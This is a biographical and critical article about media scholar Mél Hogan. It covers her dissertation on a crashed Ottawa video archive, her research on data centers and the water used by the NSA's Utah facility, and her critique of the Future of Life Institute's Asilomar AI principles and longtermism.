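# Mél Hogan: media scholar of data infrastructure, from Concordia to Queen's University

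## Career and doctoral research on a crashed video archive

Mél Hogan is a Canadian media scholar who studies the buildings that house stored data, the water and electricity those buildings consume, and the politics around them. Hogan is an associate professor of film and media at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, and has become a public critic of the artificial intelligence industry. They started out as a scholar of archives.

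Hogan came to study data centers and AI through a server that broke. Their doctoral dissertation at Concordia University in Montréal followed an online video collection that disappeared in 2009. The dissertation was research-creation, a Canadian form of academic research in which making something, such as an exhibition or website, is part of the method, so Hogan also helped make a small part of the lost collection viewable again. Online archives and AI rely on the same kind of infrastructure. A website that holds an archive needs a server, a computer that sends out files on request. Servers often stand in data centers, buildings with the power and cooling that many servers need to store and process data. Data centers also house the cloud, which is storage and computing that people rent over the internet, and the computers that train and run large AI models.

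### Posts, a lab and several journals

Hogan earned a first degree at Acadia University in Nova Scotia (1999) and completed a graphic design program at Algonquin College in Ottawa (2001). At Concordia they completed a graduate diploma in communication studies (2005), an MA in media studies (2007) and a PhD (2012). The years come from the entry *Mél Hogan* on Monoskop, an arts and media wiki. Hogan's website lists the same schools without dates, and there Hogan writes of their career as a whole, "I've moved a lot - maybe too much."

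After the PhD, Hogan took a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Colorado Boulder in digital curation, which involves selecting, describing and keeping digital material for later use. The fellowship ran from about 2012 to 2014. Ada X's *Mél Hogan*, a biography published by a Montréal feminist arts centre during the fellowship, says that it lasts two years and that Hogan will teach a seminar in spring 2013. Feminist Media Studio's *Mél Hogan* dates the fellowship to 2014–2016, which is too late. Hogan then held a tenure-track post at the Illinois Institute of Technology in Chicago (2014–2016), before moving to the University of Calgary (2016–2023) and holding what Monoskop describes as the first position at a Canadian university focused specifically on media studies and the environment. They have worked at Queen's since January 2024.

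In their Queen's University staff profile, *Mél Hogan*, Hogan says they will supervise or examine only students who use no generative AI in any part of a thesis, arguing that synthetic text is no evidence of "intellectual capacity or rigour". They also lead a project on storing data in DNA, with federal funding from the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council from 2021 to 2026. The project explores alternatives to storage that needs a lot of water and energy, but Hogan's enthusiasm is limited, and the Monoskop biography describes DNA storage as "a new techno-fix".

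In 2019, Hogan set up the Environmental Media Lab at the University of Calgary with five years of support from the Faculty of Arts. The lab was mostly virtual, and its main activity was a month-long residency for graduate students, with a $250 stipend. Residents met four times over Zoom, commented on each other's work, gave a public talk and published a piece in the lab's online journal, *Heliotrope*. The lab's own page lists nine residents between January 2021 and March 2024. The last four spoke on 28 March 2024 on subjects that included Canadian lithium and electronic waste in Guiyu, China (Hogan, 2024, *Environmental Media Lab Grad Scholars in Residence 2024 Public Talks Recording*).

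The Environmental Media Lab now appears dormant. According to a copy of its home page, it was based at Queen's from January 2024, but its list of residents ends two months later, about when the Calgary funding would have run out. The lab's page now has "archive" in its title. Hogan's current biography omits the lab and describes *Heliotrope*, which they edit with Tessa Brown, as an independent project with no affiliation.

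*Heliotrope* is one of several publications Hogan has helped edit. During and after the PhD, Hogan was art director of *Nomorepotlucks*, an arts and politics journal published online and as print on demand. Hogan and MacPhee's issue, *NMP 25*, was about archives. Hogan became an associate editor of the *Canadian Journal of Communication* in 2019 and joined the editorial team of the *Journal of Environmental Media* in 2025. They also host a podcast, *The Data Fix*.

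### How the Mediatheque worked

The collection at the centre of the dissertation belonged to SAW Video, an artist-run media centre in Ottawa now called Digital Arts Resource Centre, according to the National Arts Centre's *SAW Gallery Club SAW*. In 2002 its staff proposed to put about 500 independent Canadian films and videos on the web, complete and free to watch. The site, called the Mediatheque, opened quietly in March 2003 and officially on 26 February 2004, a year before YouTube. It had 486 productions by 238 artists, listed as "over 500" in the launch invitation, which is preserved in 16 Beaver Group's *Médiathèque* (2004).

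Most of what is on record about how the project worked internally comes from Hogan. They described it first in a web article, *Caching and Crashing the Médiathèque* (2010), and then at more length in a chapter of Lovink and Somers Miles's *Video Vortex Reader II* (2011), a collection of essays on online video. According to the chapter, the project cost $570,614. The federal Department of Canadian Heritage paid $382,917, the sponsor Xstream Labs paid $90,600, and the Canada Council for the Arts paid $25,000. SAW Video covered the remaining $72,000 or so from fundraising and its own revenue.

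The Heritage grant was for archiving, which made SAW Video an odd choice. It met none of the basic requirements of a physical archive, and Vtape in Toronto was much better equipped to clean and copy old tapes. Kevin Morris, who directed the project, thought SAW Video won the grant because its proposal described an archive and a showcase, while other centres were distributors. SAW Video planned to digitize its own deteriorating tapes, with an emphasis on older local work. But it built a looser collection, putting out an open call to artists, distributors and co-ops across the country and accepting nearly everything that came in.

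Artists received $200 per video, regardless of length, for three years of streaming rights, with a limit of twelve works each. Penny McCann, later SAW Video's director, was among the artists who hurried to submit work. Anatoly Ignatiev, the digital archivist, worked out the technical process by trial and error. A ten-minute tape took ten minutes to capture, twice as long to copy to DVD and even longer to compress for streaming, and somebody had to type in the descriptions. By Hogan's figures, each minute of video took about an hour to put online, and there were about 5,000 minutes. The plan allowed three months for the work, but the staff took just over a year.

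SAW Video could not pay for the bandwidth the Mediatheque needed. More than 5,000 people visited each month, and streaming was expensive in 2003. A local start-up, iSi Global, managed the server and supplied the bandwidth, at a steep discount or free (Hogan's informants differ). In return, the Mediatheque had to stream in RealPlayer, because iSi Global was the local representative for that software. When this arrangement ended in 2006, after three years, the company agreed to keep the archive online at no charge, effectively as a favour, and the Mediatheque relied on this for its last three years.

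The artists' contracts also ran out in 2006, and SAW Video asked everyone to continue without a fee. Hogan writes that few artists withdrew, but only about 300 of the 486 works stayed on the site, a loss of some 38%. Some of the lost works may have belonged to artists who never answered the letter.

Hogan's publications give inconsistent figures for the project's budget. The total for artists' fees is well supported. Paying $200 for each of 486 videos comes to $97,200, close to the $100,000 budgeted for the original target of 500 works, and SAW Video also says it paid $100,000. But Hogan's 2010 article puts the whole budget at $385,960 in one place and at $500,000 in another, where it says "nearly half" went on rights. Half of $500,000 would be $250,000, and nothing else on record supports that. The 2011 chapter gives $350,000 in its main text and $570,614 in a note. The $570,614 figure is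 the most reliable because it comes from the project's own executive summary and its parts add up. On that basis, artists received a little under 18% of the money. The $385,960 figure is so close to the Heritage grant that it may refer to the grant alone.

### The crash of 12 May 2009

The site went down on 12 May 2009. Douglas Smalley and Michael Lechasseur, two technicians who had worked on it, attributed the crash to a failed hard drive. The location of the machine is unclear. According to Hogan's article, the server at iSi Global crashed, but according to a note in the chapter, the crash was on SAW Video's end. In June a summer intern wrote to the artists to explain, and visitors to the site found a notice citing "circumstances beyond our control".

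The crash disabled the database that linked each video file to its title, artist, description and page on the site, but the videos themselves survived. Copies remained on a hard drive at SAW Video and on an iSi Global server in Texas, and the artists had kept their masters. McCann's office also held a stack of DVDs. Ignatiev had filled each disc to its 4.7-gigabyte limit by cutting longer works into segments and noting by hand where each segment was. Little remained of the site's design except pages that the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine and Google had happened to copy.

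It is unclear whether anyone had backed up the database. Hogan's 2010 article states that nobody had, but later cites McCann as saying that a backup existed of everything except some translations. It also includes a remark that nobody could find and relink "a recent copy". Geert Faber, who reported on a conference talk by Hogan in *It's not a Dynamic Database… It's a Dead Collection?*, understood that backups were available but that SAW Video lacked the dedication to use them. These statements are consistent if an older copy of the data survived but the working system, with its links and page templates, did not. Smalley's comment to Hogan that the web engine was "gone forever" supports this explanation. If so, the loss was partly a decision. In SAW Video's exhibition catalogue *Video Cache* (2010), McCann explains that the centre chose not to pay to restore the old site and put its effort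 into a new one. The new Mediatheque launched with more than 300 works.

Smalley, who had moved on to video preservation at Library and Archives Canada, also told Hogan that the project had broken many of the field's rules. The master files were compressed and in proprietary formats, the records of where works came from were thin, and the backup discs were consumer-grade. He said the staff would have had to work very differently if preservation had been the main aim.

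### Video Cache

Hogan's dissertation, *Crashing the Archive* (2012), covers the Mediatheque from its launch to its return online. Hogan did most of the work during the two years the site was offline. From December 2009, Hogan interviewed Morris, Ignatiev, McCann and Smalley. Hogan also read grant reports and searched the Wayback Machine for old versions of the pages, which media scholars call media archaeology.

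For the creation half of her research-creation project, Hogan proposed that McCann choose ten works from the defunct collection. Groupe Intervention Vidéo, a Montréal distributor, provided a venue and paid the artists' screening fees. The screening took place in November 2010, and the same works ran online from 24 November to 24 December on wayward.ca, an experimental site that Hogan shared with the video artist Nikki Forrest. The one-month limit was deliberate. Most websites stay up until something breaks, and Hogan wanted to see what a planned ending would do. The title, *Video Cache*, plays on the English *cache*, a computer's quick-access store, and the French *caché*, meaning hidden.

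In the catalogue, Hogan gives two reasons for working this way. Collaboration produced knowledge that an outsider could not have got, since so little about the Mediatheque was on paper. A researcher who takes part also has to keep asking how the knowledge came about and who has been left out of it. Both are fair points, but the method has a drawback, because Hogan both organized the revival, with help from the centre's director, and judged what the crash meant.

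The catalogue prints six months of email between Hogan and Forrest, the closest the project comes to a debate. Hogan cautiously suggested that access might itself be a form of preservation ("I'm not saying it is"). The more people can reach a video, the more it gets discussed, remixed and criticized, and the longer it stays in shared memory. Forrest was unsure: "Does more access mean preservation? Or does everything just become disposable?" Forrest added that an artist who has spent months on a soundtrack wants people to hear it on a real sound system. Hogan replied that the web suited works such as a video from 1997, which had almost no other outlet because festivals and distributors want videos less than two years old and historians want tapes from the 1970s and 1980s. Forrest accepted this for research and teaching but still preferred screenings with an audience in the room. By the 2011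 chapter, Hogan stated the idea more firmly, writing that if the Mediatheque was an archive at all, then in its case "preservation is access".

The exhibition's history counts against that formula. Access had ended with the crash, so the curators had to pick the ten works from ordinary DVDs kept offline in an office. The public had never seen these DVDs, and Smalley considered them poor storage, but they made the revival possible.

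### What the crash proves

Hogan's main claim is that the crash showed the archive's value. In the dissertation's abstract, she writes that the crash "signalled" an archival value that was already there. She goes further in the 2011 chapter: "The crash, in essence, generates the cultural value of the collection." Her reasoning is that rarity makes material valuable to archives. For six years anyone could watch the videos for free, and SAW Video itself admitted that the video art community never really took to the site. When the works became unavailable, they became scarce and therefore interesting.

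Hogan's argument that the crash gave the collection value has some support. Nobody had written the history of the Mediatheque while it worked, and Hogan says that *Video Cache* would not have happened if the site had stayed up. But this is weak evidence that a crash creates value. Hogan offers no measure of interest before and after, and the attention that followed was largely Hogan's own doing, through articles, interviews, and a screening of ten of the 486 works for a small audience. Hogan also warns, in both the article and the chapter, that a collection nobody can see will struggle to hold the interest of artists and researchers, which is close to the opposite view. It is difficult to hold both that preservation is access and that inaccessibility gave the collection its worth. Hogan acknowledges this difficulty by calling online archives paradoxical, but does little to resolve it.

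Hogan makes a less dramatic but much more convincing argument in the same work, that people call such events technical failures when money, contracts and law have shaped them. The Mediatheque's history supports this. A sponsor's commercial tie decided the video format. The funder wanted an archive while the staff wanted an audience, and the budget included no preservation-quality copies. The hosting agreement had also lapsed. Each of these made it harder to recover from an ordinary disk failure.

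Hogan found that funding and partnerships fail at least as readily as machines, and this pattern recurs among arts archives like the Mediatheque, a small archive in Ottawa. In the talk that Faber reported, Hogan compared the Mediatheque with two other Canadian video sites. Vidéographe's viThèque opened in 2010 after years of delay over copyright and a dispute among partners that went to court. Vtape's section of the Virtual Museum of Canada ran from 2006 to 2008, then displayed a "temporarily unavailable" notice for years. Hardware failure was not the main problem in either case. Later and independently, Sara Diamond described the media-art archives of the Banff New Media Institute and the Daniel Langlois Foundation in *The Dangers of Disappearance, the Opportunities of Recovery*. Both projects ended without warning, which Diamond attributes to institutions and people.

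Hogan chose archives that had stalled or crashed, so her cases cannot show how often archives fail. All of them were arts projects that relied on grants or partners. The Mediatheque held about a terabyte, which now fits on one cheap drive, and a second tested copy of its database would have prevented most of the trouble. Large commercial operators routinely keep several copies of their customers' data. Their storage has other weaknesses, which a hard drive failure in 2009 does little to explain.

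The video archive of an Ottawa arts centre was stored partly on a machine in Texas, on terms that a sponsor had set, and hardly anyone had reason to think about this until the archive crashed. Hogan remained interested in where data is physically kept. Their Ada X biography from the Colorado years already lists "data storage centres" among their interests, along with digital detritus and the failures of the archive.

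## Data center research, from Facebook to the NSA in Utah

### Facebook as an archive

On their website, Hogan dates their research on data centers to 2012, the year they finished their dissertation. Unlike the Mediatheque, Facebook had plenty of money and kept the photos and messages of about a billion people constantly available. Hogan wanted to know what that required.

Hogan's *Facebook Data Storage Centers as the Archive's Underbelly* came out online in November 2013 and in print in January 2015. It treats Facebook as the typical digital archive of its time, with a familiar front end and a set of buildings behind it that few users think about. A shorter version, *The Node Pole as the Archive's Underbelly?* in In Media Res, describes the buildings. Facebook's third and newest site, in Luleå, Sweden, had three complexes, each as large as the company's center in Forest City, North Carolina,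 which was twice the size of the one in Prineville, Oregon. A cold location is attractive because servers give off heat every time someone looks at an old photo, and the company has to get rid of that heat.

Hogan argues that such distant sites hide the environmental impact of "our everyday obsession with self-archiving", and that this impact should make people rethink the ideal of keeping everything available. The second point revises Hogan's earlier view. In the work on the Mediatheque, they had suggested that access was a form of preservation, but Facebook used electricity to provide uninterrupted access. In *The Archive as Dumpster*, Hogan makes a similar revision in more theoretical terms, arguing that data only seems weightless.

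The In Media Res piece compares the sizes of buildings but does not measure their electricity use or emissions. Hogan writes there that the justifications for using the energy are a richer subject than the ecological impact. That focus is reasonable for a media scholar, but the next case depended on a quantity.

### Water and surveillance at Bluffdale

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked classified documents on the agency's mass collection of phone and internet data. The NSA was then finishing a $1.7 billion data center in Bluffdale, about 25 miles south of Salt Lake City. Hogan's *Data Flows and Water Woes* (2015), an article in the journal *Big Data & Society*, is about this data center.

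Hogan argues that mass surveillance at Bluffdale depends on water. An agency that collects everything has to store it until it wants to look, and the servers that store it will fail if they overheat. Cooling them takes water, which comes through local pipes in one of the driest US states, so whoever governs the water has power over the surveillance. Hogan concludes that questions of privacy are inseparable from the physical plant that makes the spying possible, and presents water as the activists' main tool.

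Hogan frames this with new materialism, a body of theory that treats physical things, such as water, as active in social events rather than as background. In Roberts's interview about the article (2015), Hogan says it is not enough to point out that "water is matter, and that matter matters". Hogan uses the theory to draw a parallel between treating the environment as if it could never run out and feeling compelled to track everything people do.

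The parallel is suggestive but explains little, because how wasteful an agency is doesn't determine how much it spies. New materialism is more useful to the argument when it directs attention to water's physical properties. The NSA could buy its concrete and servers once, from anywhere, but it needs a nearby supplier to pipe in water every day to replace what evaporates in the cooling tower. This makes water a better target for protest than the building's other materials. Still, a reader could follow and accept the argument linking surveillance to water without knowing about new materialism.

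### The attempt to turn off the tap

Activists had the same idea before Hogan wrote about it. The Tenth Amendment Center, a group that wants states to resist federal power, and the Bill of Rights Defense Committee organized a coalition called OffNow, which drafted a model law. Marc Roberts, a Republican in the Utah House, introduced a version in 2014. It would have barred the state from giving material support, including water sales, to any federal agency that collects electronic data without a specific search warrant. WBUR (2014) reported that legislators in Maryland, California, Oklahoma and Indiana had also introduced bills against the NSA.

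A committee approved Roberts's bill in March 2014, but the legislature put it off for further study. Several residents spoke in favour of it at a hearing that November, according to the Durango Herald, and a web developer, Joe Levi, called it "a bill about civil rights". Roberts tried again in 2015 with a bill that, according to the Tenth Amendment Center, would have cut off the NSA's water only after Bluffdale had paid off a $3 million bond. The NSA was still drawing water in Bluffdale a decade later.

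The bond clause points to a weakness in the last step of Hogan's argument. Bluffdale's government controlled the water supply and could in principle have used it to restrict surveillance, but it had good reasons to keep the water running and did not want to cut it off. According to FOX 13's *Bluffdale to recycle some NSA water* (2014), the NSA had paid for seven miles of pipe and five million gallons of storage, and the city watered its parks with what the data center discharged. The city also sold water under a contract with minimum monthly payments, which stood at about $32,000 by January 2014. Other bodies had a say too, since Bluffdale buys most of its water from a regional district and the state legislature can overrule a city. *Water Use in the Tech Industry in Utah*, a research project presented at Utah State University, describes the industry's supply as a mix of city extensions,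 conservancy districts, groundwater and newly acquired rights.

Some opponents made a moral argument that held whether or not they won. In FOX 13's *Bluffdale releases water bill for NSA data center* (2014), Connor Boyack of the Libertas Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that a city selling water at a discount was subsidizing the violation of its residents' rights. His objection to the city's complicity would hold at any price, but the discount itself is doubtful. In July 2013 the NSA paid about $29,000 for 6.2 million gallons, or roughly $4.70 per thousand gallons. In 2022 Facebook was paying $1.24 per thousand in Eagle Mountain, another Utah city. The comparison is rough because the NSA's minimum payment may have covered more than water.

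The best evidence for Hogan's argument came from the NSA. When Nate Carlisle, a reporter at The Salt Lake Tribune, asked Bluffdale for the data center's water records, the city blacked out nearly all the figures. Gizmodo's *Why The NSA Is Even Keeping Its Water Bill a Secret* quotes a letter in which David Sherman, an associate director of the agency, explained that from the rate of water use "one could ultimately determine the computing power and capabilities" of the site, and from there how much intelligence it held. His reasoning followed the same steps as Hogan's, in reverse order. Utah's State Records Committee rejected the NSA's case for secrecy in March 2014 and ordered the city to release the records.

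Sherman's inference was weak, as Gizmodo noted, because cooling systems differ too much for anyone to learn much about the machines from a water bill. Two people who then saw the bills drew opposite conclusions. Pete Ashdown, who ran a Utah internet provider, wondered why an unfinished building needed so much water. James Bamford, who has written several books on the NSA, thought the amount was too small for the center to be fully running.

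### How much water the site uses

The most widely circulated forecast was 1.7 million gallons of water a day, which seems to have started as a measure of capacity. TheBlaze's *New details on NSA's new spy center and secrets from domestic eavesdropping* (2012), summarizing a *Wired* article, described a site that would be able to pump that amount. A year later, the figure was being reported as the amount the computers might need. KSL's *New Utah NSA center requires 1.7M gallons of water daily to operate* used it in the headline, but the story said that the early estimate, 1,200 gallons a minute, had since fallen to about half. Other forecasts were lower. Michigan Public (2013) gave 1.5 million gallons a day, Bluffdale's mayor said up to 1.2 million, and the US Army Corps of Engineers predicted 1 million.

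Actual use has been far below all of these. In spring 2014, an Associated Press story on KSL's website reported the first released records. The annual totals in the Standard-Examiner's *Yes, data centers use a lot of water* and in an article by Grist and The Salt Lake Tribune came from later requests to the city.

| Period | Gallons used | Gallons a day | Share of the 1.7 million forecast | Source |
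|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2013, the highest month in the first records | 6.2 million | 200,000 | 12% | KSL |
| June 2021 to May 2022 | 128 million | 350,000 | 21% | Standard-Examiner |
| May 2022 alone | nearly 13 million | 420,000 | 25% | Standard-Examiner |
| October 2024 to September 2025 | 126 million | 345,000 | 20% | Grist |

The NSA also says it returned 34.5 million gallons to the city or to the Jordan River in the year to May 2022. Subtracting that leaves net use of about 256,000 gallons a day, or 15% of the forecast. Bamford had assumed that the forecasts were sound and that use would rise once the center was working. Use did rise, but levelled off at about a fifth of the forecast, before subtracting the returned water.

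Hogan's abstract on the NSA's Utah data center refers to "the million of gallons of water it requires daily". Whether that means one million or several, it is on the scale of the forecasts, but Hogan presents it as current use. The highest monthly bill in the first records came to 200,000 gallons a day, so the abstract is too high by a factor of at least five. The Associated Press had reported that bill the year before the article came out.

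The error matters most to the complaint that the NSA was draining a desert. In 2013 the regional water district said the site would take about 1% of its demand at 1,000 acre-feet a year, the low end of its planning range. The site used about 390 acre-feet in the year to September 2025. That would meet the indoor needs of nearly 800 Utah households, but one golf resort in southern Utah used more than twice as much. Ben Abbott, an ecologist at Brigham Young University who campaigns to refill the Great Salt Lake, told Grist that data centers deserve attention but are "not something that should start our hair on fire". New Lines Magazine's *The AI boom sparks a rural rebellion in Utah* gives Abbott's estimate that all 35 data centers then in the state used a fraction of a percent of its water.

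Forecasts of capacity are somewhat useful even when actual water use turns out to be lower, because a town has to build pipes and tanks for the most a customer might draw. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a study of data centers and US public water systems, identifies this capacity to meet peak demand as the emerging bottleneck. Hogan's abstract, however, describes the servers' daily need for water.

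The power to disrupt surveillance by cutting off water depends much less on how much water is used. A building that cannot run without water is vulnerable whether it uses 350,000 gallons a day or 1.7 million, although a smaller need is easier to meet from another source. The dispute over secrecy and Boyack's complaint would have been the same at either figure.

A more serious problem for Hogan is that data centers can be cooled without much water. The DataBank campus in Bluffdale has 2.5 times the NSA's data center space but used 7.7 million gallons in the year to September 2025, a sixteenth of the NSA's total. Novva, in nearby West Jordan, filled its sealed cooling loop once, with 55,000 gallons. Its chief executive, Wes Swenson, estimates that evaporative cooling would take about 250 million gallons a year. Cooling with less water uses more electricity, however, and power stations consume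 water too. By 2022 the NSA was working to replace some of its evaporative coolers with dry ones.

Swenson gave the Standard-Examiner a reason similar to the argument in Hogan's article: "why create another dependency on a natural resource I can't control?" Operators understand that their need for water gives outsiders leverage, and they can remove much of that leverage through engineering. Activists would then have to seek leverage through the electricity supply. The NSA site draws 65 megawatts through its own substation.

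### Sealand and the limits of location

Hogan and Tamara Shepherd, then a fellow at the London School of Economics, wrote a companion article on whether people could protect their data by choosing where it is stored. It grew out of *‘Bumblehive’ and ‘Sealand’* (2013), Hogan's short essay for Culture Digitally comparing the Utah site, nicknamed Bumblehive, with a disused anti-aircraft platform in the North Sea whose occupants call it the independent state of Sealand. A company, HavenCo, had set up servers on the platform and promised customers a data haven beyond the reach of any government. The business failed repeatedly, but after Snowden's leaks the press returned to it as an answer to NSA surveillance.

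According to the abstract in Illinois Tech's *Assistant Professor of Communication Mél Hogan Published in Journal of Information Policy*, Hogan and Shepherd argue that data has in effect come to belong to whoever has the technical capacity to collect and store it, when social norms or legal deliberation should decide who owns it. They propose several policies to give people more control but doubt that any would be enough against an agency like the NSA.

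That doubt is well founded, because HavenCo had as much physical control over its location as a small company could hope for and still failed. Hogan also noted in the 2013 essay that European and Brazilian plans to store data locally, which politicians presented as protection from the NSA, could give the governments there more power. This is in tension with the Utah article, because if local control of servers does so little for the people whose data is on them, local control of water may not do much more.

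### Pasek's objection

In 2019, Hogan and the anthropologist Asta Vonderau edited *The Nature of Data Centers*, an issue of the journal Culture Machine. Its articles cover bunkers, Iceland's appeal to the industry, Google's buildings and the sound of a planned Apple site. In *The Data Center as Technological Wilderness*, Taylor (2019) asks why the industry's pictures of data centers never show people. The issue also contains the most useful criticism of Hogan's approach.

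*Managing Carbon and Data Flows* (Pasek, 2019) starts with Microsoft's data centers in Boydton, Virginia, which use more energy than the town. A critic could describe the cloud through Boydton's power lines and coal, but Microsoft does its environmental accounting for the whole company. It buys carbon offsets, which are credits for emissions avoided or absorbed elsewhere, from projects in 26 countries. One set of credits came from not building a logging road in a reserve in southern Chile, 980 kilometres from the nearest Microsoft office.

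Microsoft buys renewable energy certificates for its electricity. A wind farm earns one certificate for each megawatt-hour it puts on the grid and can sell the certificate separately from the power. A company can therefore buy certificates from Texas and call its data center in a coal region fully renewable, although no Texan electricity reaches it. Pasek calls this "fungible mediation," in which companies turn relations with particular places into interchangeable units and trade them at a distance. Microsoft's data works the same way, since customers rarely care which building holds it. The offsets can't be seen on a visit to Boydton, and Microsoft's accounts don't show the place itself. Pasek cites Hogan's Utah article as an example of work that ties the cloud to territory, and says that such work also has to follow these exchanges.

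Pasek still wants local accountability, and credits a Greenpeace campaign with pushing companies to buy renewable power on the grids they use. The objection is therefore a correction to Hogan's method, and it applies less to water than to carbon, because carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, while water saved in Oregon doesn't help Bluffdale. Companies have still begun to offset their water use. Meta, which owns Facebook, pays a Utah water district to cut back hydropower in the hottest months to help fish in the Provo River. Eagle Mountain's city manager described the company's minimum goal as being "water neutral".

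Pasek also describes how freely a large company can choose its sites. Virginia had to outbid other states for Microsoft with grants and tax cuts. The NSA considered 37 other locations before choosing Utah. A state that threatens to cut off water may deter new data centers, but it has far more power over an existing one, because the owner cannot move it.

### From one site to a field of study

After the Utah article, Hogan increasingly worked with others and wrote about the industry as a whole. Her work from this period includes "Big Data Ecologies" (2018), an article in the journal *Ephemera*, and *The Data Center Industrial Complex* (Hogan 2019), a three-part podcast series with Sean Willett. They recorded the interviews in 2017 and 2018 and released one episode a year from 2019 to 2021. The first is about the people, ideas and concrete behind data centers, the second about their visibility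 and about companies that profit from tracking people, and the third about land, water and energy. At least five of the ten listed guests, including Pasek, also wrote for the Culture Machine issue, so the circle of people working on the topic was still small.

In their project on DNA data storage, Hogan considers whether data could be kept without data centers. The technique encodes files in synthetic DNA. The Canada Foundation for Innovation says that DNA can hold information for thousands to millions of years, and cites a rough estimate that it uses 100 million times less energy than current storage. Hogan studies it as part of what they call "genomic media", the use of DNA for computing and archiving. If it worked at scale, the Utah argument would no longer apply, because an agency that kept its archive in DNA would need very little cooling for it, and a city would have no water supply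 to cut off.

By the 2020s, humanities and social science research on data centers had a name, critical data center studies. A shared online bibliography, *Critical Data Center Studies*, lists work on Irish peat bogs, Arctic Norway, Singapore and India. In *The making of critical data center studies*, Edwards, Cooper and Hogan (2025) say that scholars outside engineering turned the data center into an object of study in its own right, and that the field has since moved from making hidden infrastructure visible to studying how efficiency, policy, popular culture and environmental destruction are connected.

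The bibliography supports the claim of growth, but the achievements that the three authors list are changes in what scholars study, which all three helped to make. They also credit journalists and artists. Journalists deserve that credit in Utah, where Carlisle's request for a water bill produced the first figures that anyone could use to check Hogan's article. Such figures can still be hard to get. Eagle Mountain agreed in 2018 to keep Meta's monthly water use confidential. Jill Koford, a Republican state representative, has since sponsored a bill that would make data centers report their water use to the state, though the public would see only the combined total.

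## The critique of the Asilomar AI principles and longtermism

Hogan first wrote about data centers and their surroundings, and later turned to the people who propose rules for AI. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), written with Gwendolyn Blue of the University of Calgary, criticizes the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Its main target is the Asilomar AI principles, 23 voluntary principles from the institute's January 2017 conference. The article brings Hogan into direct argument with the AI safety movement, the researchers and campaigners who fear that advanced AI could escape human control.

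*Getting democracy wrong* appeared on 31 December 2024 in a journal issue about AI's "publicity", or how AI comes to public attention. In *(Un)Stable Diffusions*, the issue's editors, McKelvey, Redden and colleagues (2024), argue that hype helps technology companies keep power and steer policy. Blue and Hogan extend this argument to people who warn about AI. They argue that the institute's process promotes longtermism (the view that protecting humanity's long-term future is a key moral priority), excludes the public, and strengthens the industry's control over the rules.

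### The 1975 conference

The name Asilomar comes from a conference ground in Pacific Grove, California, and recalls a debate among biologists in the 1970s over the safety of their research. In 1972 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, and his colleagues proposed putting genetic material from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Such combined genetic material is called recombinant DNA. Some feared that the new organisms would be hazardous, and Berg held a first meeting on laboratory safety at Asilomar in January 1973. In 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee that he chaired published a letter calling for a halt to the research until scientists understood the hazards better. The letter led to the first voluntary moratorium in the history of molecular biology.

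The better-known conference followed in February 1975. Over four days, 140 scientists, with a handful of lawyers and journalists, worked out terms for lifting the moratorium. They settled on containment, using physical and biological barriers to keep new organisms inside the laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned these terms into guidelines for the research it funded.

Berg thought the conference succeeded because it kept to plausible risks that technical experts could deal with. Critics object to that restriction. Blue and Hogan take their title from Ben Hurlbut, who argues that the model gets democracy wrong because a shared idea of the public good should guide a technology, not only the ideas of people who stand to profit. Some of the original organizers also came to doubt the model. Many of them attended a follow-up meeting 25 years later, which concluded that biotechnology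 had become too polarized for consensus and too commercial for scientists to regulate themselves. Berg wrote in 2008 that "it will simply be too late" once corporate scientists dominate a field.

### The 2017 principles and the pause letter

Before the Asilomar conference, Future of Life Institute staff collected opinions from existing reports, distilled them into a list of principles and surveyed the invited guests, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Small groups at the conference then revised the list, and a final survey measured support for each version. Every principle in the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants.

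The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has five principles on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. The ethical principles cover topics such as privacy, autonomous weapons and the use of AI in courts. The longer-term ones cover self-improving AI, "catastrophic or existential risks", and superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

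Blue and Hogan find many of the principles vague. Principle 3, for example, is that there should be "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policy-makers, which suggests that conflict between them cannot be healthy. Principle 12 gives people control over data they generate but not over data that others collect about them. This reading of principle 12 is fair, although principle 13 partly fills the gap by stating that uses of personal data should not unreasonably curtail people's liberty.

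Their account of the conference is less reliable. They write that over 1,000 people took part, but the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) gives the number as 146. The same page lists 1,273 AI researchers who signed the principles, which may be where the larger number came from. The correct figure would have strengthened Blue and Hogan's case, since a gathering of 146 invited guests is more exclusive and almost exactly the size of the one in 1975. They also say that the sessions dealt largely with "ways to circumvent regulation" and with the inevitability of superintelligent AI. The programme in Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, doesn't support this. The session on law was about how laws and treaties could keep pace with AI, and the one on superintelligence had the subtitle "Science or fiction?"

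In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. Companies and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, and liability for harm that AI causes.

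Blue and Hogan see this as the Asilomar model with its steps in a different order. The biologists paused so that they could meet, whereas the institute called for a pause six years after its meeting (five, by Blue and Hogan's count). The comparison is reasonable, because the Future of Life Institute itself cites the 1975 conference as a precedent in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

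### Longtermism and the charge of distraction

According to Blue and Hogan, longtermism leads the institute to dwell on speculative disasters while playing down the harm AI already does to people. The harms they list include surveillance, racism and sexism, bad working conditions and environmental damage, for which they cite Hogan's Utah article among other works. They rely on the philosopher Alice Crary, who holds that longtermism draws attention away from present misery and leaves harmful economic structures unexamined. In *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, Crary (2026) has since called longtermism the main ideological instrument of "reputation-laundering" around the big AI companies.

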